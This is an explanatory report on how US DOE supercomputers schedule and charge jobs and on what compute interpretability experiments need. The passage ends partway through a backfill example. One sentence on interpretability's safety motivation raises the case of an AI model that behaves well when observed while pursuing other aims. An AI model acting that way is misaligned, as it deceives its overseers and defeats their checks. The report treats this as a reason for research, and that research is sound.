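# Batch Scheduling on US Department of Energy Supercomputers and the Short Experiments of Interpretability Research

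## How public supercomputers are shared, and what interpretability researchers do

A supercomputer is a large collection of computers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for one program to run across thousands of them at once. Each node has its own processors and memory and, on most recent machines, several GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns some of the largest supercomputers and opens them to researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies, who share them by submitting jobs to a queue. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, are possible users, and they mostly run many small experiments rather than one large computation.

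### Three machines

Frontier is at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, Aurora is at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in Illinois, and Perlmutter is at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The hardware figures below come from OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, ALCF's *Aurora Machine Overview* and NERSC's *Perlmutter Architecture*. The scheduler, listed in the last row, is the program that determines when each job starts.

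| | Frontier | Aurora | Perlmutter (GPU nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Lawrence Berkeley |
| Nodes | 9,856 | 10,624 | 1,792 |
| GPUs per node | 8 (AMD) | 6 (Intel) | 4 (Nvidia) |
| GPU memory per node | 512 GB | 768 GiB | 160 GB on 1,536 nodes, 320 GB on 256 |
| Scheduler | Slurm | PBS | Slurm |

The GPU counts depend partly on convention. Each Frontier node has four AMD packages with two chips in each, which the software presents as eight separate GPUs. Each of Aurora's six Intel GPUs also has two halves, but ALCF counts each pair as one GPU. Memory per node is therefore a safer comparison. Perlmutter also has 3,072 nodes without GPUs, which matter little for work on AI models. Frontier's node count is somewhat uncertain. OLCF's overview lists 9,856 nodes, but OLCF gives the largest job it accepts as 9,472 nodes, and *ORNL Site Report & Feature Discussion*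 (Ezell and Peltz, 2024), a talk by two Oak Ridge staff members, puts that maximum at 9,408.

Frontier and Aurora are "leadership" machines, meant for problems that need much of a machine at once. DOE Office of Science's *ASCR at 40 World Leading Computing Facilities* describes the two leadership facilities as places where researchers compete for time to work on grand challenges, while NERSC supports the missions of the office's six science programmes. The difference shows in the number of people each centre serves. OLCF has about 1,500 users and 250 projects a year, by Ezell and Peltz's count. NERSC has more than 11,000 users, and over 1,100 projects used it in 2024, according to DOE Office of Science's *National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC)*. A crude division of each machine's yearly capacity by its centre's number of projects gives roughly 345,000 node-hours per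 project for Frontier and 39,000 for Perlmutter, counting its CPU nodes. (A node-hour is one node held for one hour. The nodes differ, and no machine runs full all year, so only the rough ratio means much.)

The leadership label also comes with a DOE mandate that a large portion of Frontier's use come from very large jobs. To meet it, OLCF urges users to run jobs as large as their code allows and gives large jobs a head start in the queue. Ezell and Peltz report that in 2024, jobs on at least 20 per cent of the nodes, or more than 1,800 nodes, took up 54 per cent of Frontier's computing time.

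### One job, from login to charge

A project needs an allocation, which is a grant of node-hours for a period, before its members can run anything. OLCF grants allocations through three competitive programmes that require peer-reviewed proposals. The sample usage report in its user guide shows a project with 20,000 node-hours, enough to keep a single node busy for more than two years or all of Frontier for about two hours.

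Suppose a member of such a project wants one Frontier node for an hour. They connect over the internet to one of 17 login nodes, which they share with other users. Login nodes are for editing code, managing files and submitting work. OLCF warns that it may kill heavy processes on them without notice, so models have to run on the compute nodes, which only the scheduler can assign.

The researcher therefore writes a batch script, a short text file that contains both the request and the commands to carry out once the scheduler has granted it. A minimal one looks like this:

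```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH -A ABC123
#SBATCH -N 1
#SBATCH -t 1:00:00
srun python experiment.py
```

The second line gives the project whose allocation the job uses, the third the number of nodes, and the fourth the wall time, meaning elapsed clock time. The last line launches the program. OLCF's sample script has the same form but asks for 1,024 nodes, which suggests OLCF wrote it for users who run large jobs.

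The command `sbatch` submits the script, and the request becomes a batch job with the status "pending". The time from submission until the job starts is the queue wait, which the project is not charged for. The researcher can log off and do other things until the job has run, which OLCF presents as the attraction of batch work. But NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* compares its queue to the line for an amusement-park ride, where people may stand for hours to ride for a few minutes, and warns that a job can wait much longer than the maximum time it is allowed to run.

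When the job's turn comes, the scheduler gives it exclusive use of a node and starts the script there. Printed output goes to a file. If the program finishes early, the job ends early. If it is still running when the hour is up, Slurm kills it, although the script can request a warning signal some minutes beforehand so the program has time to save its work. Either way, the node goes back to the scheduler, and anything the program had loaded into GPU memory is lost.

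OLCF then works out the charge:

node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time)

The formula ignores how heavily a job uses its nodes. In OLCF's example, a job that holds six nodes for an hour is charged six node-hours even if it uses only two processor cores on each. A job that requests an hour but finishes in 30 minutes is charged for 30 minutes, and a program that crashes because of a bug is charged for the time it ran. NERSC says it charges for what a job made unavailable to others, so someone who holds a node for two hours, computes for ten minutes and spends the rest looking at plots is charged for two hours.

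NERSC multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the job's class, which it calls a QOS (Slurm's term, short for "quality of service"). The ordinary factor is one, so 35 minutes on three GPU nodes comes to 1.75 charged hours. The "premium" class has a factor of two or four and moves a job up the queue. Each QOS has its own priority, charge factor and limits on size and time, but all jobs wait in a single ordered queue, and the QOS affects where a job enters it.

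On Aurora, named queues serve much the same purpose, and users choose between them. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* lists, among others, a "debug" queue for jobs of one or two nodes and up to an hour, and a "prod" (production) queue for jobs from 256 nodes up to the full machine and up to 24 hours. The rest of the procedure differs from Frontier's mainly in its commands. ALCF's *Running Jobs using PBS* describes two steps, getting the nodes and then running tasks on them. A job is the period for which someone holds the nodes, and a task is a single run of a program within that period. One job can contain many tasks, run one after another or side by side.

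### Why there is a queue

Letting anyone log in and use whatever nodes were free would defeat the purpose of a leadership machine. Small users would occupy scattered nodes at all hours, so a simulation that needs 5,000 nodes at once could rarely run. A scheduler can hold nodes as they come free until it has enough for such a job. It can plan this ahead because every job has a latest possible end time, set by its wall-time request. ALCF rejects any job without this request.

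Nodes held back for a large job stand idle until it starts, which is the reason OLCF gives for not running jobs strictly in order of arrival. Like other centres, it uses backfill, letting smaller and shorter jobs run in the gaps where they will not delay the large job ahead of them.

A project that needs nodes at a guaranteed time can ask OLCF for a reservation, which blocks a set of nodes from general use for a fixed window. OLCF charges for the entire window even if the nodes sit idle, so the charge for 2,000 nodes over eight hours is 16,000 node-hours. It cancels the reservation if activity drops below half of the reserved resources for more than 30 minutes. The guide's example of a good reason to ask is a live demonstration at a conference. If a project only needs quick turnaround, OLCF recommends requesting a priority boost.

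Interactive sessions, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results immediately, also go through the scheduler. The researcher requests a session with the same options as a batch job and waits in the same way if the nodes are busy. OLCF says users need such sessions occasionally, mostly while developing or debugging code.

### What interpretability researchers look at

Engineers choose how a neural network learns, and training then sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond recording their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the internal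 mechanisms behind a behaviour.

Much of the evidence comes from activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected individual neurons of language networks by hand and found some whose activations tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In probing, a more systematic method, researchers train a small classifier on the activations of one layer to test whether it can recover some property of the text, such as sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so researchers also intervene by changing some activations partway through the computation and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

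Much of the motivation is safety. Barez and colleagues argue that measures based on behaviour, such as adversarial testing or training on human ratings, are not robust against a model that behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. But they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

None of this is possible through a chat window. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure. With an open-weight model, anyone can obtain the weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run it. They conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for mechanistic interpretability. An open-weight model is sufficient for some questions, but others also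 require the training data or the training code.

Researchers cannot read or change a closed model's activations, which is the most basic obstacle to studying one, but Michaelov and colleagues point to two others. A chat service usually combines a language model with other components, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search. Any of these may shape the reply, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given behaviour. The provider may also change the system between experiments. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Researchers whose experiments build on each other need a model that stays fixed, as a downloaded copy does.

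Someone then has to run that copy, and *eDIF* (2025), which describes a shared European service for interpretability research, points out that even open-weight models need computing power that many academic institutions lack. On hardware alone, the DOE machines look like a good answer to that shortage, with more than 60,000 GPUs in Aurora and additional ones in Frontier.

It is much less clear that the centres' system for sharing this hardware, which was built for long, planned, very large runs, suits interpretability research. A typical interpretability run needs one or a few nodes for minutes or hours, and the researcher often cannot decide on the next run before seeing the results of the last. Slurm can chain jobs so that a second starts only if the first finishes without an error, but this helps only people who already know what the second job is, as a climate modeller with a year of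 simulation to run usually does.

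## What interpretability experiments ask of a computer

Most interpretability experiments run a model that someone else has already trained. In a forward pass, the model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), computes activations layer by layer, and produces a score for every possible next token. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would affect a chosen output. It takes longer than a forward pass, and it needs more memory because the GPU has to keep activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Training a large model takes forward and backward passes over trillions of tokens, while an interpretability experiment may need one pass or many thousands.

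### The main kinds of run

The simplest experiment is to read activations. The researcher attaches a few lines of code to chosen layers, runs a prompt and saves the numbers those layers produce. Once a small model is in GPU memory, a short prompt takes a fraction of a second to run, and the researcher will spend far longer studying a plot of the activations than the GPU spent computing them.

To train a probe, a researcher collects many such readings, and a study usually needs one probe for each property at each layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) covers four groups of concepts, including sentiment and truthfulness, in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Probe training took about three hours on a single A100, the type of Nvidia GPU in Perlmutter. Researchers can start on the next layer without inspecting the probe for the previous one.

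In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and checks whether the output changes. For example, the researcher might copy an activation from a prompt about Dallas into a prompt about Savannah and see whether the model now names the capital of Texas. Each swap requires a forward pass, so the number of passes depends on how many parts of the model the researcher tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has about 459,000 neurons at every token position in its MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Testing all of them one at a time would take about 459,000 passes for one position in one prompt.

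Researchers therefore estimate the effects with gradients. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system from Stanford and the research group Transluce, compute for each neuron

attribution = activation × ∂(output score) / ∂(activation)

where the output score is the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores. One forward and one backward pass give this number for every neuron at once. It is a straight-line estimate of what the output would lose if the neuron were set to zero, so it can be wrong, and researchers usually confirm the most important neurons with real interventions.

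Even with shortcuts of this kind, a large sweep can take a day. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a run time of about 24 hours for 2,000 prompts on one A40, a less powerful Nvidia card, or roughly 43 seconds per prompt. The time rose to about 48 hours when the method also tested pairs of features and kept up to 800 of them. The paper describes the computation needed to remove features one at a time as prohibitive.

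Steering changes a model's activations while it is writing, to shift its behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. They sorted the relevant neurons into 20 clusters, tried both switching each cluster off and doubling its activations, and generated 50 replies at each setting, or 2,000 in total. A second language model judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent. Switching off one cluster of 13 neurons raised the share of harmful replies from 28 to 88 per cent, although about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent.

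*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses steering to trace connections between features, changing one feature at a time and recording which features in later layers respond. The complete map for 19 layers of Gemma-2-9B took 3.89 hours on one A100. The slowest layer took 29 minutes and later layers took less than ten each, so the work would also divide easily into short jobs.

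An attribution graph shows which internal components contributed to a particular output and how they affected each other. Reported times for building one vary enormously:

- *DifFRACT* (2026) allows up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one H100, the generation of Nvidia GPU after the A100. It studies an image-generating model, and each graph explains a single feature at one layer, one position and one step of the process, so the next question costs another graph.
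- Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100s, which is about nine GPU-seconds each.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* involved about 10,400 graphs, and all its main experiments together took about 37 hours on one GPU, or under 13 seconds per graph.

The nodes of such a graph can be neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train an extra network that expresses the model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from such features, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training transcoders for a 4-billion-parameter Google model before building any graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a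 library for training "cross-layer" transcoders, whose features can feed into several later layers.

This training is the most demanding item on the list, in storage as well as time. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and each outputs 2,304 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 120 TB, but OLCF gives a project only 50 TB in its shared working area on Frontier's file system. Such a project would have to train a few layers at a time or recompute activations as it goes. Many projects can skip this training by downloading features that others have trained or by working without them. Arora and colleagues use ordinary neurons because their earlier research found that circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

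Researchers need labels to make sense of features, and automatic labelling uses other language models to write them. In *ADAG*, an "explainer" model is given the text that activates a cluster of neurons and writes a description. A "simulator" is then given only the description and the text, and predicts where the cluster will respond. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. On eight clusters from a well-understood circuit, the automatic labels scored about the same as a human expert's for what activates a cluster (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for what the cluster does to the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, which could make 20 attempts and keep the best. Labelling also requires running two more 8-billion-parameter models, the explainer and simulator for inputs, and an internet connection, because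 the ones for outputs run on Anthropic's servers.

### How researchers choose the next run

Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, says researchers who are exploring often don't yet know the right question. They might start from something as vague as what changes inside a language model when its developer trains it to chat. He tells them to run many experiments, plot the results in many ways, and keep asking whether they are learning enough per unit of time.

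Understanding begins once researchers have a hypothesis that evidence could count against, for example that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda expects researchers to return to exploration when a result looks strange or the hypothesis turns out to be badly posed. During distillation, they write up the work and add the stronger baselines and statistical checks needed to persuade a sceptic.

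In the next post in the series, *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process of getting from an idea for an experiment to its results. He argues that a project needs a series of these loops that cannot run in parallel, because the researcher starts out confused and each answer affects what to ask next. He considers short loops one of the big advantages of mechanistic interpretability over other kinds of machine learning research.

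Most of his practical advice follows from this. He recommends notebooks, which let a researcher run a few lines of code at a time while the model stays in memory. He also recommends testing code on the smallest available model first, and running a quick and dirty experiment before a long and conclusive one. He says researchers sometimes have to accept a delay, such as when training a model or an SAE, but suggests that they can often use less data or add tests that reveal a failure early.

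This is advice from one very experienced researcher, not a measurement of how people in the field spend their time. Arora and colleagues similarly describe circuit interpretation as an ad hoc process in which researchers go through many sources of data, such as the texts that activate a feature and the results of targeted interventions, and sort features into groups largely by hand. They consider this a bottleneck and built *ADAG* to remove it.

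The main test in *ADAG* was a circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand, for answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The pipeline found a cluster and labelled it "Dallas Texas". Switching the cluster off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Arora and colleagues say that the pipeline needed no human in the loop. That is true of the run itself, but people still chose the prompts, the number of clusters and the threshold for including a neuron. Knowing the circuit in advance also made it easier to tell that the pipeline had worked.

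Other projects automate less. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that is meant to reduce the human work of labelling groups of features and uses existing tools to build the graph.

### Exploratory runs and planned runs

Whether an experiment suits a batch queue depends partly on its length, but probably more on whether a researcher has to see the result before choosing the next experiment. The ranges below are for a small model and combine reported figures with rough estimates, especially for reading activations, training SAEs and labelling.

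| Run | Typical length and GPUs | Repetitions | Must a person look before the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Seconds, 1 GPU | One per prompt | Usually |
| Training a probe | Minutes to hours, 1 GPU | One per layer and concept | Not within a sweep |
| Activation patching | Under a second per swap, up to 1–2 days per sweep, 1 GPU | Dozens to many thousands | Yes, to choose what to patch |
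| Steering | Minutes to hours, 1 GPU | Tens of replies per setting | Yes, to choose what to steer |
| Attribution graph | Seconds to 40 minutes each, 1–4 GPUs | One to about 10,000 | Usually, to interpret it |
| Training an SAE or transcoder | Hours to days, 1 or more GPUs | One per model or layer | No |
| Automatic labelling | Minutes to hours, 1 or more GPUs | One per feature or cluster | No |

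SAE training, labelling and large sweeps are planned runs. The researcher can write down every step in advance, submit the work and come back the next day. Exploratory runs are short, and a person reads each result before deciding what to try next. The same method can be used in either kind of run. Someone who builds one attribution graph to find out why a model gave a strange answer is exploring, whereas building 10,000 graphs for a fixed list of addition problems is a planned run that a batch system could handle well.

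The two kinds also need different code. Arora and colleagues made their code faster by combining backward passes, processing several prompts at once, and dropping nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations. Nanda lists nnsight among the flexible tools that help exploration, and argues that such tools are worth having even if they are less efficient for any given experiment. So exploratory work will often use a GPU inefficiently, because rewriting the code would take longer than the experiment.

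Planned runs are also small by the standards of a supercomputer. The 10,000 addition problems took about 24 GPU-hours. That would be three node-hours on Frontier if its GPUs matched an H100, but they are slower, so it might take several times as many. The main experiments of *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* took 37 GPU-hours, which would occupy a four-GPU Perlmutter node for a little over nine hours. A project with 20,000 node-hours, like the one in OLCF's sample usage report, could repeat either set of runs hundreds of times. Published figures understate what a project uses because they generally leave out failed attempts and most of the exploration, but these projects would still be small if they used ten times the published amounts.

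Automation might turn a week of exploratory work into one long job that no one has to watch, if a system like *ADAG* can choose and interpret its own follow-up experiments. At present, *ADAG* runs a fixed sequence of steps on prompts that a person has picked.

### How many nodes a model needs

Nearly all the models so far have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues' largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, already needs more than one GPU in their set-up. Interest in bigger models is likely to grow. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards testable tasks relevant to safety problems in today's models. The strongest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than Gemma-2-2B.

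The weights set a minimum size for the job, because they have to be in GPU memory before anything can run. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

nodes needed = (2 bytes × number of parameters) ÷ GPU memory per node, rounded up

A 16-bit format is the natural choice for model weights on Frontier. OLCF recommends BF16 for machine learning there because the GPUs round very small numbers to zero in the 16-bit alternative, FP16. Slides from a Frontier training workshop by AMD (2023) list 16-bit formats and 8-bit integers for the GPUs' matrix units, but not the 8-bit floating-point format in which some developers now release their models. Compressing the weights to 8-bit integers would halve the memory they need but would introduce small errors in the activations that the researcher wants to study.

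Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, so its weights take up 810 GB. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world, and the leading Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion parameters.

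The first number in each cell of the table is the minimum for the weights alone, and the second is the minimum when a tenth of the memory is left free for other things. The Perlmutter column assumes nodes with 80 GB GPUs, and NERSC has 256 such nodes.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Frontier | Aurora | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 TB | 4 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 7 |
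| Kimi K3 | 5.6 TB | 11 / 13 | 7 / 8 | 18 / 20 |

Several of the minimum node counts leave very little memory to spare. ALCF gives the GPU memory of an Aurora node as 768 GiB, or about 825 GB, so Llama 3.1 405B technically fits on one node with 15 GB left over, but in practice it needs two. Four Frontier nodes have 2,048 GB and could hold Mistral Large 4 with 48 GB left over, or 1.5 GB per GPU, which is too little to do much with. Kimi K3 on 11 Frontier nodes would leave only 32 GB, or about 0.4 GB per GPU. Many very large models use only some of their weights for any given token, but this saves little memory here because the selection changes from token to token and all the weights have to be available.

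The memory needed for activations depends on the experiment. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each passing on 16,384 numbers per token, so saving them all takes about 4 MB per token, or 4 GB for a 1,000-token prompt. Two Frontier nodes have 214 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 50,000 tokens if nothing else needed the space. But a backward pass requires keeping several other sets of numbers for each layer, and SAEs have their own weights. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, memory use peaked at 36.45 GiB for a model whose weights take about 18 GB at 16 bits. A margin of a tenth may therefore be too small for some methods.

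If the memory allowed for Kimi K3 is doubled, the model needs 22 nodes on Frontier, only about 0.2 per cent of the machine, and 14 on Aurora, only about 0.1 per cent. On Perlmutter it needs 35, which is about 2 per cent of the GPU nodes but 14 per cent of those with the larger-memory GPUs, so the biggest models require a larger share of that machine.

A job like this would also make little use of the fast network that lets thousands of nodes work together. If each node holds a block of consecutive layers, it only has to send the next node the output of its last layer. For Llama 3.1 405B and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that output is 33 MB, which a Frontier node can send in about a third of a millisecond at its peak rate of 100 GB per second. Loading the weights takes far longer, and a batch job must load them each time it starts.

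Researchers mostly study smaller models, which need only part of a node. Gemma-2-9B fits on a single GPU on any of the three machines, and even Qwen3 32B, with 64 GB of weights, needs two of the eight GPUs in a Frontier node. By contrast, the jobs that Oak Ridge counts towards its large-job share each use more than 1,800 nodes, enough to hold well over a hundred copies of Kimi K3.

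## How priority favours large jobs, and how small jobs still get in

OLCF ranks almost all interpretability jobs below the very large ones because they are small. But a small job can often run without a long wait, in a gap that none of the jobs ranked above it can use.

### How Slurm calculates priority

Slurm can run jobs strictly in order of arrival, but its default is to combine several factors, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*. The result is a single number for each waiting job, its priority, and jobs with higher numbers rank higher. SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm, and SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) gives the number as a weighted sum. Leaving out a few terms that matter less here, it is:

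priority = (age weight × age factor) + (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + (size weight × size factor) + (QOS weight × QOS factor)

Slurm gives each job a value between 0 and 1 for each factor. The age factor rises while the job waits, the size factor depends on how many nodes it requests, and the QOS factor depends on its class. ULHPC, the University of Luxembourg's computing service, explains that the fair-share factor compares the computing time a group was promised with the time it has used. Groups that have used a lot recently therefore get lower priority. The computing centre chooses how much weight each factor has.

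Suppose a centre sets the age weight to 1,000 and the size weight to 500, and ignores everything else. A one-node job that has waited long enough for its age factor to reach 1 has about 1,000 points. A new job for the whole machine has 500, so the small job is ahead. If the centre raises the size weight to 2,000, the new job has 2,000 points. The small job's age factor is already at its maximum, so a steady supply of full-machine jobs would outrank it indefinitely.

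### Frontier's credit for large jobs

Oak Ridge avoids this problem by measuring everything in time. In a talk to other Slurm users, ORNL (2019), the laboratory that houses OLCF, showed sample settings with an age weight of 31,536,000, which is the number of seconds in 365 days. The age factor reaches 1 after 365 days, so the weight multiplied by the factor is just the number of seconds the job has waited. The same settings give Slurm's own size and fair-share factors a weight of zero. A script adds a credit for size when the user submits the job, also in seconds. The formula then becomes:

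priority = time waited + credit for size + credit for QOS − penalty for overspending

The sample settings seem to be for a much smaller Oak Ridge cluster, but ORNL's code for simulating Frontier's scheduler treats size the same way. It gives the largest jobs 8 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, or eight days that they have not actually waited. Ezell and Peltz presented these credits for Frontier in September 2024:

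| Job | Share of the machine | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645 to 9,408 nodes | 60 to 100% | 8 days |
| 1,882 to 5,644 nodes | 20 to 60% | 4 days |
| 1 to 1,881 nodes | Under 20% | None |
| Debug QOS | Any | 2 days |

As of June 2026, OLCF's user guide lists the same size credits, except that the top class now extends to 9,472 nodes. It also ranks debug jobs above production jobs of the same size class, but does not give the advantage in days. OLCF divides jobs below 1,882 nodes into three classes, which differ only in how long a job may run.

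Suppose a researcher submits a one-node job on 1 March. A 6,000-node job submitted before 9 March ranks above it, and because both then gain priority at the same rate, the large job stays ahead until it starts. A 6,000-node job submitted on 10 March or later ranks below the small one. Unlike the size weight of 2,000 in the example above, Oak Ridge's credit is a head start of fixed length, so a small job that waits long enough will outrank every new arrival.

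Oak Ridge has long used such credits. In 2008, NCCS's *Scheduling Policy* gave eight days to jobs on more than 6,000 processors of Jaguar, an earlier Oak Ridge machine. On Summit, Frontier's immediate predecessor, jobs using at least 60 per cent of the nodes got 15 days, and those using at least 20 per cent got ten.

The penalty for overusing an allocation is much larger than any of the credits. OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025) explains that OLCF lowers the priority of a project that has used up its allocation, rather than locking it out, so that projects with hours left go first but the machine stays busy. The reduction is 30 days once a project has used its whole allocation, and 365 days once it has used more than 125 per cent. Slurm does not allow negative priorities, so ORNL starts every job from a base of 500 days.

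OLCF also makes exceptions to these penalties. From October 2024 it suspended the 30-day penalty for some INCITE projects, according to *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment*, its yearly report to DOE on its work (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025). The INCITE programme gets about 60 per cent of Frontier's time, and OLCF wanted to be sure of delivering all the hours it had promised to INCITE that year.

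### How Aurora and Perlmutter favour large jobs

ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* ranks larger jobs higher and lets shorter jobs gain priority faster while they wait. Priority also depends on the type of project and whether it has hours left. A one-node, half-hour job ranks lower because it is small but gains priority faster because it is short, and the policy gives no weights that would show which matters more. ALCF advises users to state the run time as accurately as possible.

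ALCF also promotes large jobs at the start of each week, on what it calls Big Run Day. It raises the priority of capability jobs, which use at least 20 per cent of the machine (about 2,125 nodes on Aurora), if they are submitted to the production queue by 6 p.m. on Sunday, though it may skip a week. Grouping large jobs probably also saves time. When a full-machine job ends, all its nodes come free together and another can start immediately, whereas a full-machine job that follows many small ones has to wait for the last of them to finish.

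Large jobs have another advantage at ALCF when a project runs out of hours. In the first 11 months of the allocation year, capability jobs from projects in INCITE and ALCC, DOE's two large allocation programmes, stay in the regular queues until the project has used 125 per cent of its allocation. The project's smaller production jobs go to low-priority queues once the allocation is used up. ALCF calls these "backfill" queues, a narrower use of the word than the one below.

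Argonne's policy and ORNL's 2019 talk both list allocation type among the factors that affect priority, which may disadvantage interpretability researchers in particular. A new field is most likely to get computing time through a discretionary award, which the centre itself makes, and neither centre is likely to rank discretionary projects above INCITE ones. The stated aims of Oak Ridge's discretionary programme include bringing in "new and nontraditional research topics", and its average award on Frontier in 2024 was about 28,800 node-hours, according to Abraham and colleagues.

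NERSC encourages large jobs by charging half the normal rate for jobs in the regular QOS that use at least 128 of Perlmutter's GPU nodes, or about 7 per cent of them. A ten-hour job is charged 640 node-hours if it uses 128 nodes, but 1,000 if it uses 100. The discount gives a group a reason to combine its work into bigger jobs, but it does not move other groups' jobs down the queue.

Jobs on Perlmutter start with a priority set by their QOS and gain one point per minute, according to NERSC's *Job Scheduling*. Jobs in the interactive QOS start high enough that they are very likely to get nodes immediately. Only two jobs per user gain points at any time, so someone who submits 50 probe-training jobs at once cannot build up 50 high-priority jobs by waiting. The other 48 can still run if there is room for them.

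### Why the centres do this

DOE's mandate for large jobs includes a target for capability jobs, which OLCF and ALCF both define as jobs that use at least 20 per cent of a machine's nodes. On Frontier, that is 1,882 of 9,408 nodes, which is also the size at which the four-day credit begins. Capability jobs should account for at least 30 per cent of the node-hours used in the calendar year after a new leadership machine arrives, and at least 35 per cent in later years.

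Frontier has gone far beyond that:

| Share of Frontier's node-hours used by capability jobs | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 35% |
| All projects | 79.1% | 57.6% |
| INCITE projects | 77.9% | 56.2% |
| ALCC projects | 90.5% | 53.6% |

These figures come from Abraham and colleagues. Ezell and Peltz's figure of 54 per cent for 2024 is slightly lower, presumably because they gave their talk in September, before the year ended. The share fell in both large programmes, so a change in the balance between them cannot explain the whole drop. In July 2026, OLCF's *Center Reports* listed no assessment newer than 2024's, and it is hard to tell from two years whether the share will keep falling.

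Abraham and colleagues attribute the result partly to staff who help users adapt their programs to more nodes and partly to the scheduler, in which OLCF "aggressively prioritizes" capability jobs. Without that priority, capability jobs' share would probably be lower, but nobody outside OLCF can say by how much. Frontier exceeded its 2024 target by more than 22 percentage points, so if the target were the only consideration, OLCF could probably let more small jobs go first. But OLCF also describes its mission as enabling science that would be impossible without a leadership machine, and one-node jobs rarely fit that description.

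OLCF says the credit for large jobs is also meant to counteract an incentive that backfill creates. Small jobs fit into gaps and start sooner, so someone who could run one job on 2,000 nodes or 20 jobs on 100 nodes each might choose the 20.

### How backfill works

A centre can switch off backfill in Slurm. Slurm then tries to start jobs in strict order of priority, according to *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark.

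Suppose a machine has 100 nodes, and at noon a job called Large, which needs all of them, reaches the head of the queue. Ten nodes are free. One running job holds 50 nodes and has to end by 2 p.m., and another holds 40 and has to end by 3 p.m., so the earliest guaranteed start for Large is 3 p.m. Without backfill, ten nodes would stand idle for three hours and another 50 for one hour, wasting 80 node-hours.

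With backfill, the scheduler goes through the rest of the queue in order of priority. It starts any job that fits on the free nodes and will end by 3 p.m. Suppose four jobs are waiting behind Large:

| Job, in order of priority | Request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 nodes, 1 hour | Starts at noon, ends by 1 p.m. |
| B | 4 nodes, 6 hours | Waits, because it could run until 6 p.m. and delay Large by three hours |
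| C | 6 nodes, 3 hours | Starts at noon, ends by 3 p.m. |
| D | 4 nodes, 2 hours | Starts at 1 p.m. on A's nodes, ends by 3 p.m. |

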